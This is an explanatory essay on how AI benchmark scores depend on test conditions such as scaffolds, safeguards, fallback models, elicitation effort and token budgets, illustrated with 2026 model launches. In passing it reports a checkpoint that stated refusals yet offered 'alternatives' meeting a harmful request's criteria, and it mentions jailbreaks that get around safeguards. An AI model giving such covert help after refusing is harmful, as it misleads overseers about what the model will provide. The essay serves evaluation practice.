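# Reporting the Conditions Under Which an AI Evaluation Result Holds

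## What an evaluation score depends on

An AI evaluation tests what an AI system can do or how it behaves. Many publicly reported results come from benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, called items, with a method for scoring them. Researchers and companies use benchmarks to compare AI systems. GPQA-Diamond, a science benchmark, has 198 multiple-choice questions. SWE-bench Verified has 500 software problems, and a system solves one by writing code that passes a suite of tests.

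Benchmarks have influenced AI research for decades. According to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), the best AI of the day did no better than plain statistical methods on a 1987 speech benchmark from the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, and this result helped cause a long funding shortage. In 2012, a neural network's win on ImageNet, an image-classification benchmark, set off the deep-learning boom.

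An evaluation condition is any feature of how someone ran a test that could change the result if it were different. People repeat scores far more readily than they repeat these conditions, which can have a large effect. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, gave Qwen3-8B the same 1,319 school mathematics problems, with the same prompts and scoring, and changed only one condition, the maximum length of an answer. The model scored 0.08% with a limit of eight tokens (the word fragments in which language models read and write) and 93.18% with a limit of 1,024. At eight tokens, the software cut off every answer before the model could finish.

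### How a benchmark run works

A run starts when the evaluator's software puts an item into a prompt template, which adds instructions such as how to format the answer. *Why benchmarking is hard*, by the research group Epoch AI, compares four common implementations of GPQA-Diamond and finds that their prompts are worded differently. Their default temperatures, which control how much randomness goes into the choice of each token, also differ, with values of 0, 0.5 and 1.

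The prompt goes to the system under test, which is everything that produces the answers: the model, its settings, its safeguards and its scaffold. The scaffold, or harness, is the software around the model that gives it prompts, tools, memory and retries. It may be a few lines of code for a multiple-choice question, but for a software problem that takes many steps, it determines which tools the model has and what happens after an error.

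The system works within an inference budget, which limits the tokens, time or money it may spend on a task. A grader decides whether the answer counts as correct. The grader may be a person, a program that looks for the right letter or runs the code, or a second language model. Grading includes finding the answer in the text, and the rule used to find it can affect the score. When Verma applied three different extraction rules to the same set of outputs, the score ranged from 54.59% to 90.37%.

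If the system tries each item several times, an attempt rule turns the tries into one mark. Under pass@1 only the first try counts, while under pass@k any success in k tries counts. Finally the evaluator averages the marks over the items. In symbols, for n items and k tries at each,

$$S=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}A\big(G(x_i,y_{i1}),\dots,G(x_i,y_{ik})\big)$$

where $x_i$ is an item, $y_{ij}$ is the system's answer to it on try $j$, $G$ is the grader, which returns 1 or 0, and $A$ is the attempt rule (for pass@1 it keeps the first mark, and for any success in k tries it takes the maximum). The formula looks more self-contained than it is, because the answers $y_{ij}$ themselves depend on the model version, the scaffold, the inference budget and the setting, which covers such things as internet access and cues that give the test away. They also depend on elicitation, the work that evaluators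 put in after training to bring out what a model can do on a test, such as prompting, tool design or fine-tuning. Written out with everything in view:

score = f(model version, scaffold, elicitation, inference budget, attempt rule, items, grader, setting)

*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) covers much the same factors as this list but groups them differently. It separates a system's identity (its name, version, architecture and any fine-tuning) from its operational context (its settings, tools, inference budget and hardware).

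### What "model X scores 70%" leaves open

The sentence specifies only one of the function's eight arguments, the model, and does so imprecisely if the developer has released several versions under one name.

A benchmark's name does not fully specify what a model was tested on. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI left out 23 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified when it tested o3 and o4-mini, because of infrastructure trouble. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, object to the usual "model, benchmark, score" format for this reason. They trace the statement that GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH to a report by the testing firm Artificial Analysis of the model's accuracy on the advanced part of MATH-500, one of several benchmarks in the MATH family.

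The scaffold can change a result by more than the gap between rival models. Epoch AI found that changing only the scaffold shifted SWE-bench Verified results by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) examines a more extreme case, a benchmark for agents that fetch data from an unreliable source. The scaffold retried failed requests, removed duplicate rows, paged through the results and submitted the final answer. Agents running on two leading models, Kimi and Claude, both averaged 97.5, and a rule-based program with no language model scored 96.8. Claude's score therefore mostly reflected the scaffold. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) makes the point more generally, describing the evaluations of 2018 to 2023 as measuring a "model-prompt-dataset-metric arrangement" and seldom a model in isolation.

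Some conditions have little effect on scores in some tests. When Epoch AI varied prompts and temperatures for the model gpt-oss on GPQA-Diamond, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, a spread too small to distinguish from chance with 198 questions. Developers' own scores on that benchmark also match independent runs. Omitting a condition from a report therefore does not make the score wrong, but a reader who has only the score cannot tell whether the omitted condition was harmless or one that matters, such as an eight-token limit.

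Verma recommends reading a result as "a sentence, not a scalar". Jo and Wilson (2025) argue in *Position* that a benchmark score is an inference about capability and never a direct measurement of it.

### An invented example

In this invented example, a company sells a language model called Larch. Three teams test how well the same version checks invoices for errors.

| Condition | Set-up A | Set-up B | Set-up C |
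|---|---|---|---|
| Scaffold | Prompt only | Spreadsheet and code tools | The company's invoicing product |
| Elicitation | Default prompt | Two weeks of tuning on separate items | The product's standard prompt |
| Inference budget | 2,000 tokens per item | 200,000 tokens per item | 20,000 tokens per item |
| Attempt rule | First try only | Any success in five tries | First try only |
| Items | 200 public invoices | The same 200 | 200 invoices from one hospital |
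| Grader | Matching program | The same program | The hospital's accountant |
| Setting | Isolated test machine | Isolated test machine | Copy of the hospital's ledger |
| Score | 41% | 88% | 59% |

The 41% supports the claim that Larch gets about two in five of the public invoices right when asked once, with a plain prompt and a small budget. The 88% supports the claim that Larch produces at least one correct answer for most of those invoices when given good tools, a large budget and five tries. The 59% supports the claim that the product, run as this hospital would run it, handles about three in five of the hospital's invoices to its accountant's satisfaction.

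Each of the three teams could truthfully report its own number as Larch's score. No one can tell from the table why B scored 47 points higher than A, because the scaffold, the elicitation, the budget and the attempt rule all changed at once. To learn what the tools contributed, a team would have to repeat set-up A with only the tools added.

### Three claims a score may have to support

Readers put scores to different uses, and the conditions that matter depend on the use.

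A best-case claim describes what a system can do at its best. Assessing whether a model could help with a cyberattack requires this kind of claim, since a determined attacker will not stop at the default prompt. Elicitation, inference budget and scaffold matter most, because a weak choice in any of them can hide an ability. The attempt rule matters almost as much. Epoch AI uses best-case results in its index of model capabilities. When it has several results for a model on one benchmark, under different thinking efforts or hosting providers, it takes the highest. This suits an estimate of the model's ceiling but would greatly overstate its ordinary performance.

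Low scores are weak evidence against a best-case claim. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) borrows from cognitive science the distinction between competence, an underlying capacity, and performance, its expression on one occasion. A child may fail a test about other people's beliefs because she misunderstands the wording, and a language model may fail the same test because it cannot answer in the required format, even though it assigns the right answer a higher probability than the alternatives. The book adds that one success does not establish a capacity either.

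A typical-case claim concerns what a system usually does. It depends most on the attempt rule, the items, and how close the settings are to those ordinary users have. A system that succeeds once in five tries on every item would score 100% under Set-up B's attempt rule but about 20% on an average single try. *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies, warns that the choice among pass@k, a majority vote and a mean over tries changes what the test measures. In *NIST benchmark reliability*, a comment on draft US guidance, researchers at Princeton went further and asked for reliability to become a separate objective, arguing that accuracy is necessary but not sufficient.

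Typical-case claims also cover tendencies, such as how often a system takes risks. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) explains that more ability never hurts a score, whereas a system can fail a task by being too cautious or not cautious enough. A single figure for a tendency therefore depends heavily on which situations the test includes.

An in-use claim is about what a system will do in one particular use, such as in a given hospital, on a given set of invoices or with a given staff. The setting and the test items matter most for such a claim. Next come testing the exact system with its safeguards switched on and having a grader who counts as correct what the user would. General evidence is weak support for this kind of claim. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) observes that a provider's evidence of capability does not show whether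 the buyer's workflow preserves the test conditions. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *More than Marketing?*, cite a study of five AI tools in a US hospital, none of which was as accurate as experts' labels had led people to expect.

A system can have a high best-case score and still perform poorly in use. It can also perform better in a careful deployment than in a careless benchmark run, as set-up C beat set-up A. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) proposes asking what claim a measurement supports, under which conditions and with what assumptions, instead of what score the system achieved.

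### Who relies on scores, and why they seldom see the set-up

Buyers are probably the largest group. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST, the US standards institute, lists business decision-makers, procurement specialists and technical integrators among the users of evaluation reports. Vendors can give these buyers very little information. In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) examined 39 forms that vendors had filled in for US state and local governments. The form included a question about performance, but 21 of the 39 responses gave no results. Others gave statements such as "90% response accuracy based on internal testing", and none of the reported evaluations used a public dataset. Vendors said they worried about what competitors would learn. Some buyers also had little interest in detail, and one said the only question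 of interest was how the product solved the problem.

Hospitals rely on accuracy figures for software that affects patients. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* reports that 71% of US hospitals used predictive AI inside their electronic record systems as of 2024, mostly to forecast patients' risks. The scores of these tools depend on conditions in the same way that chatbots' scores do. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* reports that 70.7% of the hospitals using machine learning in 2024 checked the accuracy of all or most of their models, and that 58.1% evaluated and monitored models after installation. A hospital that does neither has only the accuracy figure supplied with the product.

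*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) maps the field for a simulation. In that map, regulators watch leaderboards, technical reports, audits and news coverage but cannot observe a system's capabilities directly. Safety teams at AI companies use scores to judge whether a model has crossed a danger threshold that the company set in advance. They can also look up how their colleagues ran the test, which outside safety researchers usually cannot do.

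Hardy and colleagues interviewed 19 people in the United States who had used benchmarks at work or decided against it. The academics generally found public benchmarks adequate for following research progress. People in product and policy jobs often did not, and they used scores mainly to rule models out. A low score could stop a deployment, but a high one did not guarantee it. Nineteen interviews are too few to show how common this is, but it seems a sensible way to treat scores reported without the conditions under which they hold.

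What a reader can find out about a result depends partly on who reports it. First-party results come from the model's developer, and third-party results from anyone else. The developer knows the set-up but has a product to sell. A third party has less reason to overstate the model's performance, although Dave and colleagues note that evaluators may take money from the companies they evaluate. A third party also may not know all the conditions of its own test. When Epoch AI tested open models through commercial hosting services, some services cut answers off before they reached the advertised maximum length. With one service, the instruction about how hard to reason never reached the model, so three supposedly different levels of effort gave the same performance.

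Even when testers know the conditions behind a score, readers often don't see them, because leaderboards and announcements have room only for a model, a benchmark and a number. In the large public collection that Reuel and colleagues assembled, 96.5% of results lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test.

### Disclosing conditions and running a good test

A tester can disclose everything and still run a bad test. For the eight-token run, Verma reports the model, the software version, the limit and the share of answers cut off, so readers can see that 0.08% shouldn't be taken as a measure of the model's mathematical ability. Conversely, a careful team sometimes runs an excellent test and a press release reports only the percentage.

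Evaluators who tune their prompts on the same items they use for the final score tend to overstate it. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science counts this among the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. Disclosing the overlap doesn't correct the score, but it lets readers discount it or ask for a new run on fresh items. Construct validity, which is whether the items measure the intended ability at all, is a separate problem that reporting the settings won't resolve.

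Checking for disclosure takes less work than checking for quality, and the two are easy to confuse. Kuehnert and colleagues found that the coalition of governments behind the vendor forms reviews them mainly for completeness and leaves each agency to judge the quality of the answers.

Good testers also have reasons to withhold some details. Published questions can leak into the training data of later models, and a full account of a test on weapons or hacking could serve as a manual. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry ministry (ISED), advises evaluators to withhold dangerous items but explain how they built and validated the dataset in enough detail for outsiders to assess the result.

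## Which model, safeguards and scaffold were tested

In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic released a single set of weights, the numbers a model learns in training, as two products. Claude Fable 5.1 is open to everyone and has safeguards that block some requests about biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5.1 relaxes some of those safeguards for vetted customers. Anthropic tested both on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 tasks done by typing commands into a computer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports scores of 60.9% for Mythos 5.1 and 55.8% for Fable 5.1. Each score has a standard error of 1.6 to 2 points, so the gap is about twice the standard error of the difference and is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

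The size of such a gap depends on the benchmark. R&D World (2026) lists scores for the June predecessors, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which also shared one underlying model. On an older version of Terminal-Bench, Mythos 5 scored 88.0 and Fable 5 scored 84.3. On SWE-bench Pro, a test of ordinary software repairs, they scored 80.3 and 80.0, presumably because the repairs set off the safeguards less often.

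### Version, settings and tools

One product name can cover several sets of weights. On August 6, 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-5.6 Sol for ChatGPT users but kept the July version in Codex, its coding tool. *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) distinguishes the two versions by month, but a reader who sees a score for "GPT-5.6 Sol" elsewhere may not know which version was tested. OpenAI also warns that its comparison figures for older models come from the latest versions of those models and may differ from the figures it published at launch.

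Developers save snapshots, or checkpoints, throughout training and often test several. Anthropic's results come from the final snapshot unless it states otherwise. Anthropic also keeps a "helpful-only" version of its models, without safeguards, for safety tests.

The reasoning setting controls how much work a model does before it answers. OpenAI runs its capability tests at the highest setting and its safety tests at the lowest, because most people use that setting. The safety and capability results in one model report can therefore come from two different configurations. A higher setting doesn't always raise the score. On FrontierCode, a benchmark of 150 coding tasks, Fable 5.1 scored best at medium effort. At higher settings it solved more tasks correctly but also made small unrequested changes in other files, which the grader treats as failures.

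A system prompt is a set of standing instructions given before the user's request. Anthropic found that the safety instructions on its claude.ai website improved Mythos 5.1's handling of harmful requests. An instruction to be brief reduced Fable 5.1's stray edits on FrontierCode, but Anthropic left it out of the reported runs to avoid altering the official test. System prompts can also contain mistakes. BenchCAD asks a model to write code for a machine part from pictures of it, and its original system prompt had a typo that swapped all four camera positions.

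Tools can make a larger difference than any of these settings. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 on Chartography, a benchmark of 100 chart-reading tasks, with and without tools for running code and cropping images. Its average score over five runs was 42.6% without the tools and 86.2% with them. On GDP.pdf, a test of reading professional documents, Fable 5.1 scored about the same without similar tools (85.4%) as with them (85.1%). The older Fable 5 rose from 82.7% to 87.1% with tools, so it trails Fable 5.1 without them but leads with them. Gaps of two or three points on 100 prompts may be partly chance, but readers who saw results for only one setting would not know that the order is in doubt.

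### How the scaffold changes a result

The SWE-agent project made an early measurement of scaffold effects in 2024. Its researchers kept the same model, GPT-4 Turbo, and improved the software through which it worked on code. Marie (2026), in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, puts the gain at 10.7 percentage points. GPT-4 Turbo is now long outdated, but Epoch AI's tests on SWE-bench Verified showed that newer models are still sensitive to their scaffolds.

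Part of the effect comes from how the scaffold presents the material. OfficeQA Pro has 133 questions about old US Treasury bulletins. Databricks, which created the benchmark, supplied the documents as images and measured 57.9% for Fable 5. Anthropic supplied extracted text and measured 67.1% for Mythos 5. Anthropic attributes differences of this kind mainly to the document format and says that using images lowers all models' scores, though the lighter safeguards on Mythos 5 may also have contributed.

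A long task can outgrow a model's context, the text the model can take into account at once. Many scaffolds then replace the earlier steps with a summary, a process called compaction. If the summary omits a requirement, the model may later violate it. Time limits also affect results, since a correct solution can fail because it is slow or because the machine running it is. Anthropic describes earlier versions of Terminal-Bench as very sensitive to time limits and computing resources. Version 4.0 lengthened the limits and gave some tasks more memory and processing power, and Anthropic found that these changes also reduced how much the choice of scaffold mattered.

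Scaffolds also differ in how they handle failures. Toolathlon tests agents three times on each of 108 office and research tasks. Anthropic's models Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 74.7% and 79.9% in the company's own runs, but 71.6% and 76.2% on the public leaderboard. Anthropic traced the difference to runs in which the benchmark's official scaffold produced nothing, 8 of 324 for Sonnet 5 and 11 of 324 for Opus 4.8. The leaderboard counts these empty runs as failures by the model, which is defensible if users would encounter the same breakdowns, but not if the test setup was at fault.

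The cleanest of the 2026 comparisons changed only the number of agents. Anthropic ran Fable 5.1 on 166 tasks from ProgramBench, in which a system rebuilds a program from its compiled file and documentation. It tested three arrangements: a single agent, a fixed team of five, and a lead agent that could start any number of helpers. The team of five reached a score of 0.6 in half the single agent's time. The lead agent with helpers was only somewhat faster than the single agent but finished with the highest score. Both multi-agent arrangements used extra tokens to gain speed.

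### The launch tables of September 2026

Four companies announced models in the first days of September 2026. As Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026) noted, Meta was trying to keep pace with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in a week when all of them had major announcements. Each published a table that compared its new model with its rivals. On DeepSWE, a set of 113 long software tasks, the new models had these scores:

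| Model | Developer | DeepSWE score |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 67.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 73.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 74.1% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Meta | 75.4% |

No one ran the four models in one experiment, and the top three scores span 1.7 points, or about two tasks out of 113, so they don't reliably put Meta in first place. Fable 5.1's score of 67.4% is also oddly low. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.3* reports 74.0% on DeepSWE for Anthropic's Opus 5, although Fable 5.1 beats Opus 5 on most of the benchmarks in Anthropic's summary table. The scaffolds may have differed, because Meta took its rivals' DeepSWE scores from a public leaderboard, according to Marie, whereas the 67.4% is Anthropic's own figure. Anthropic offers another explanation, that the hidden tests often fit only one reference solution and failed some of Fable 5.1's more thorough solutions.

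Marie, who writes a newsletter on language models, traced figures from one table to the next. In its notes on methods, Google cites Anthropic's announcement as the source of the 75.4% for Opus 5 on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer by screen, mouse and keyboard. OpenAI's table for GPT-6 Astra lists 55.8, 42.0, 52.3 and 37.3 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, the same four figures that Anthropic had published for Fable 5.1, Fable 5, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The table's three figures for Claude models on another benchmark, Humanity's Last Exam, also match Anthropic's.

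Marie calls this strong evidence of copying, and Anthropic's system card adds to it. The public Terminal-Bench leaderboard listed 44.5% for Fable 5 and 51.8% for Opus 5, so OpenAI's figures of 42.0% and 52.3% almost certainly come from Anthropic's internal runs. The 37.3% for OpenAI's own GPT-5.6 Sol comes from the leaderboard. That row therefore compares Claude models running in Anthropic's scaffold, Claude Code, with an OpenAI model running in Codex.

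Where companies did not share a source, their figures for the same model could be far apart:

| Benchmark and model | Anthropic's table | Meta's table |
|---|---|---|
| OSWorld 2.0, partial credit, Opus 5 | 75.4% | 68.3% |
| OSWorld 2.0, full completion, Opus 5 | 39.6% | 31.4% |
| AutomationBench, Opus 5 | 26.9% | 50.3% |
| AutomationBench, GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.6% | 46.7% |
| GDPval-AA v2 rating, Opus 5 | 1824 | 1824 |

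Anthropic's notes partly explain the OSWorld gap. Anthropic used the tasks that the benchmark's creators released in August 2026, with later repairs, some of which it had suggested. It reran Opus 5 on them and warned that the results were not comparable with those from earlier releases. Meta's table doesn't show which release Meta used. If it was an older one, the two figures could both be right. The gap between the companies' models depends on which figure is used, since Muse Spark 1.3's score of 66.9% is 1.4 points below Meta's figure for Opus 5 and 8.5 points below Anthropic's.

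The AutomationBench gap is harder to explain. This benchmark places an agent in a simulated company and checks whether it has updated the right records and sent the right messages. Zapier's official *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard*, from which Anthropic took its figures, uses a private set of tasks and gives credit only when every check passes. Zapier puts the variation between runs at about 1%, so chance can't explain a 23-point difference. But there are also scores from a version with nearly the same name. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AutomationBench-AA* (2026) describes this version, which measures the share of objectives a model completes without breaking any business rules. Opus 4.8, an older model than Opus 5, scored 48.5% on that measure. Meta's 50.3% for Opus 5 would fit this sort of scoring, but this is a guess because Meta specifies neither the measure nor the task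 set.

Even a single company's table can change. eesel AI's *Meta Muse Spark 1.3* reproduces Meta's table from launch day, which gives the new model 49.4% on AutomationBench and 89.4% on DeepSearchQA, a web-research benchmark. Meta's own page gives 49.6% and 90.3%. The rivals' scores on both benchmarks are the same in the two versions, except that GPT-5.6 Sol's DeepSearchQA score is 93.0% in the launch-day copy and 93.1% on Meta's page.

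There is a good case for reusing published scores. Marie sees nothing wrong with it when the company identifies the source and the procedure is the same. A company that reruns a rival's model may get a poor result because the set-up is unfamiliar, whereas the rival knows how to get the best from its own product. Meta's *Muse Spark Eval Methodology* says that, for an earlier Muse Spark release, Meta guarded against this by reporting either the rival's published score or its own reproduction, whichever was more favourable to the rival. Reuse can also be accurate. Anthropic's results for Opus 5 and Fable 5 on Terminal-Bench 4.0 were within the noise of the leaderboard's. The two tables agree on GDPval-AA v2, a test of professional work, because one outside firm, Artificial Analysis, ran all the models.

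The objection is that a company may test its new model with the newest scaffold, the highest reasoning setting and weeks of adjustment, then compare the result with rivals' scores from an older or cheaper set-up. Meta's rule of taking the more favourable score reduces the unfairness to rivals, but neighbouring cells in a table can then come from different procedures. Anthropic avoided the problem by rerunning Opus 5 on the new OSWorld tasks. Where a rerun isn't practical, a note on the source and set-up of each borrowed figure would at least let readers see which rows to distrust.

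### When a weaker model answers some of the questions

In June 2026, testers of Anthropic's Fable 5 had to decide how to handle answers that came from a different model. Anthropic had released Fable 5 with classifiers, programs that screened each prompt for sensitive topics. In Anthropic's own apps, a weaker model, Opus 4.8, answered the flagged prompts. Developers who connected through the programming interface got a refusal unless they enabled the same fallback. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* (2026), an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that testers using Claude Code had to search separate logs to find out which model had done the work, because the switch to Opus 4.8 appeared nowhere else.

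The choice of scoring rule can be written out. Suppose a share *r* of the items goes to the fallback model. The main model gets a fraction *a* of its own items right, and the fallback model gets a fraction *b* of the rerouted items right. Three scores are then possible:

$$S_{\text{service}}=(1-r)\,a+r\,b \qquad S_{\text{refusals fail}}=(1-r)\,a \qquad S_{\text{untouched}}=a$$

The testing firm Vals AI published the first two. They hardly differed on its overall index, at 75.14% and 74.92%. On the science benchmark GPQA Diamond, Fable 5 scored 93.18% with the fallback and 55.56% when refusals counted as failures, which moved it from second place to 94th. The difference, *rb*, is the part of the score that came from the weaker model, Opus 4.8. It is 37.62 points, or about 75 of the 198 questions, so Opus 4.8 supplied roughly two-fifths of the correct answers in Fable 5's higher score.

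Artificial Analysis (2026) used the service score in its Intelligence Index, a composite of ten benchmarks. Fable 5 came first with 64.9, about five points ahead of the best model from any other company, but Opus 4.8 handled about 8% of the tasks in its place. The organisers of Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, reported that the safeguards diverted about 35% of the tasks. On the tasks that Fable 5 completed alone, it passed 22.8% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 23.8%. With the diverted tasks included, the figures were 22.0% and 24.0%.

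Those who favour testing the service can point out that people use the service. *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), guidance from Singapore's AI safety institute, advises evaluators of deployed systems to gain access as users do and to reproduce the tools, filters, guardrails and memory. By that standard, removing the rerouted answers would make the test less realistic. Artificial Analysis also disclosed the fallback beside the score.

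A leaderboard of models can lead readers to attribute a score to the named model. Anthropic can adjust its classifiers at any time, so the service's score can change while the model's weights stay the same. According to DeepLearning.AI's article, a score without classifiers would describe a version that the public can't use. Scoring only the items the classifiers leave untouched doesn't solve the problem, because the classifiers, not the tester, determine which items remain. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, saw an extreme case when Opus 4, an older Claude model, refused over 90% of a test on dangerous pathogens. The model's high score on the rest was based on less than a tenth of the questions.

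I'd be wrong to treat these as rival answers to one question.

The service score suits a buyer who will have the fallback switched on and whose requests resemble the benchmark's. A biology laboratory would trigger the fallback far more often than an accountant would. A developer who leaves the fallback off needs the score that counts refusals as failures. Someone who wants to know what the weights can do needs a test of Mythos 5, which outside testers could not access at the time.

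The same problem arose with Fable 5.1, whose official AutomationBench score was 31.4%. Zapier discloses that Opus 5 handled 260 of the 657 tasks, or about 40%, and leaves the entry, which it considers not directly comparable, out of its rankings by business area. Anthropic calls the result a substantial gain over Fable 5, which scored 17.05%. But on this benchmark Fable 5 scored zero whenever its safeguards intervened, while Fable 5.1 could fall back on another model. Some of the 14-point gain may therefore come from the change in how the test handled blocked requests.

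The unit in which a tester reports fallback also matters. For Fable 5.1, Artificial Analysis found that other models produced about 4% of the output tokens across its index. In Anthropic's ProgramBench comparison of agent teams, the fallback model completed at least one turn in 72% of runs but completed under 1% of all turns. A reader given only the first of these two figures would think the fallback model was used far more than a reader given only the second.

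### Pre-release checkpoints and safeguards that fail

Outside safety testers often work on a model before its release, when the developer may still be training it or adjusting its safeguards. The released version can then behave differently from the tested one, as happened in 2025 when Meta entered an experimental version of Llama 4 on a public leaderboard. In a late 2025 comparison of eight developers by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, four entries state that the final rounds of safety tests used the released version.

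SecureBio had access to two pre-release checkpoints of GPT-5.5 for a week in April 2026. OpenAI had switched off the filter that blocks biological content, which suited a test of knowledge better than a test of refusals. The later checkpoint scored 52.0% on a virology test, higher than every other model SecureBio had tested. It refused fewer harmful prompts than GPT-5.4, but GPT-5.4 had been tested with its filters on. SecureBio concluded that it could not tell how accurately the new model would refuse in deployment.

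Switching off a filter doesn't remove every safeguard, because training also teaches a model to refuse. On a set of protein-design tasks, the GPT-5.5 checkpoint refused so often that SecureBio could draw few conclusions from the remaining answers. In one task the model stated a refusal in every run but sometimes went on to offer an "alternative" that met many of the original criteria. A scorer who marked every refusal as zero would have missed this help. Helpful-only versions exist partly so that testers can measure abilities that refusals would otherwise hide.

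A low score with the safeguards on supports the claim that an ordinary user will get little dangerous help while the safeguards work, but it doesn't show that the model lacks the ability to give that help. If someone steals the weights or finds a jailbreak (a prompt that gets around the safeguards), the score without safeguards becomes the relevant one. OpenAI runs its jailbreak tests on the model without the full set of production safeguards, so a poor result there measures the strength of one layer and may overstate how easily an attacker could get harmful help from ChatGPT.

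## How much effort and computing went into the result

Even with a model's safeguards switched off, a test may not show everything the model can do, because the testers may have written a clumsy prompt, left out a useful tool or ended the runs too early. The elicitation gap is the difference between what a model did in a test and what it would do with better elicitation, and it can be very large. Meta ran a hacking benchmark without any special elicitation. When Google's Project Naptime applied some basic techniques to the same benchmark, the score on one class of tests rose from 5% to 100%.

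### Why a failure proves less than a success

Let $S(e)$ be the score a system gets with effort $e$, which covers both the elicitation and the inference budget, and let $C$ be the best score that any feasible effort would give. Then

$$\text{gap}(e)=C-S(e),\qquad C=\max_{e'}S(e')\ \ge\ S(e)$$

Testers observe $S(e)$ but never $C$. A success shows that the system can do the task at that effort, and a failure shows only that this effort was not enough. But a model can also succeed by a lucky guess. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) count a task as within a model's reach only if the model solves it in at least two of five separate runs.

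The asymmetry matters most when a developer uses a low score to rule out a danger. If the score is too low because the testers made little effort, the developer may release a hazardous model without the protections it needs. Attackers can then keep improving their methods for as long as they have access. According to *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, research has found that elicitation can improve performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. A developer can allow for such gains by acting well before a score reaches the danger threshold.

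Testers can't show that no better prompt exists, so they can't prove that a result is the best a model can do. They can instead limit the claim to particular kinds of attackers. AISI matches its elicitation to attackers with different levels of prompting skill, subject knowledge and computing budget. If a model fails at a task with $60 of computing per run, that is fair evidence that a lone amateur would fail with it too, but weak evidence that a government would.

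### Running an elicitation experiment

AISI's protocol and the July 2026 guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science describe compatible procedures. Testers first need a baseline, such as the model's score with a plain prompt and default settings, so they can measure what each later change adds. AISI also has them decide which type of analysis to use.

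Next, the testers run a pilot. The network suggests setting aside two to five items for it, few enough for the testers to read every answer. They look for gross failures, such as a tool that doesn't start or an answer format that the grader rejects.

The network suggests starting with 70–80% of the remaining items for tuning and 20–30% for the final score, with no overlap and no looking at the final set during tuning. It calls these percentages a rule of thumb because the absolute number of items matters more. On a small benchmark, the split leaves few questions for the final score. A fifth of GPQA-Diamond's 198 questions is about 40, and a score near 50% on 40 questions has a standard error of about 8 percentage points.

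The testers use the tuning set to try changes to the prompt, the reasoning effort, the tools or the scaffold, and they record each change, the reason for it and its effect. AISI's researchers also report the changes that didn't help, mainly so that colleagues don't repeat them. These reports help outsiders too, because a low score is better evidence that the model can't do the task after a dozen serious attempts than after one.

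Testers use their judgement about when to stop tuning. They may stop because the money has run out or because further changes no longer raise the tuning score. Only the second reason suggests that little room for improvement remains, and only through the kinds of change they tried. After stopping, they run the chosen configuration on the final set and report that score.

The separate final set protects against overfitting, the opposite error to weak elicitation. Suppose a tester tries 50 prompts on the same 40 questions, and each prompt has an independent 50% chance of answering each question correctly. The best prompt will score about 68% on average by luck alone, but only about 50% on new questions. Real prompts tend to succeed and fail on the same questions, so the inflation is usually smaller. An overfitted score can cause a false alarm in a danger test or mislead a buyer in a sales comparison.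 The network adds that elicitation still matters when measuring typical performance, but the tuned set-up must then reflect how the model would perform in practice.

### The score as a curve

A good prompt can't rescue a run that ends too soon. Researchers can show the effect of the inference budget by plotting the score against the number of tokens used. For run $i$, McFadyen and colleagues take the final score $s_i$ and the token count $\kappa_i$ at which the run first reached it. The score at a budget of $t$ tokens is then

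$$S(t)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}s_i\,\mathbf{1}(\kappa_i\le t)$$

where the last factor is 1 if the run got there within $t$ tokens and 0 otherwise. One set of long runs therefore gives the score at every smaller budget for no extra money, provided the model doesn't pace itself to a limit it knows about.

McFadyen and colleagues, most of them at AISI, tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026, well beyond the budgets that published evaluations normally use:

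| Benchmark | Usual budget, in tokens | Extended budget | Average gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-bench Pro | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

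The first two gains varied by 10 or 11 points between models, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems. The runs were also generous, since a model could submit answers repeatedly and any correct one counted. In half the runs, the model also got automatic feedback on whether each answer was right, which few users could provide. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points with this feedback and 8.3 without it.

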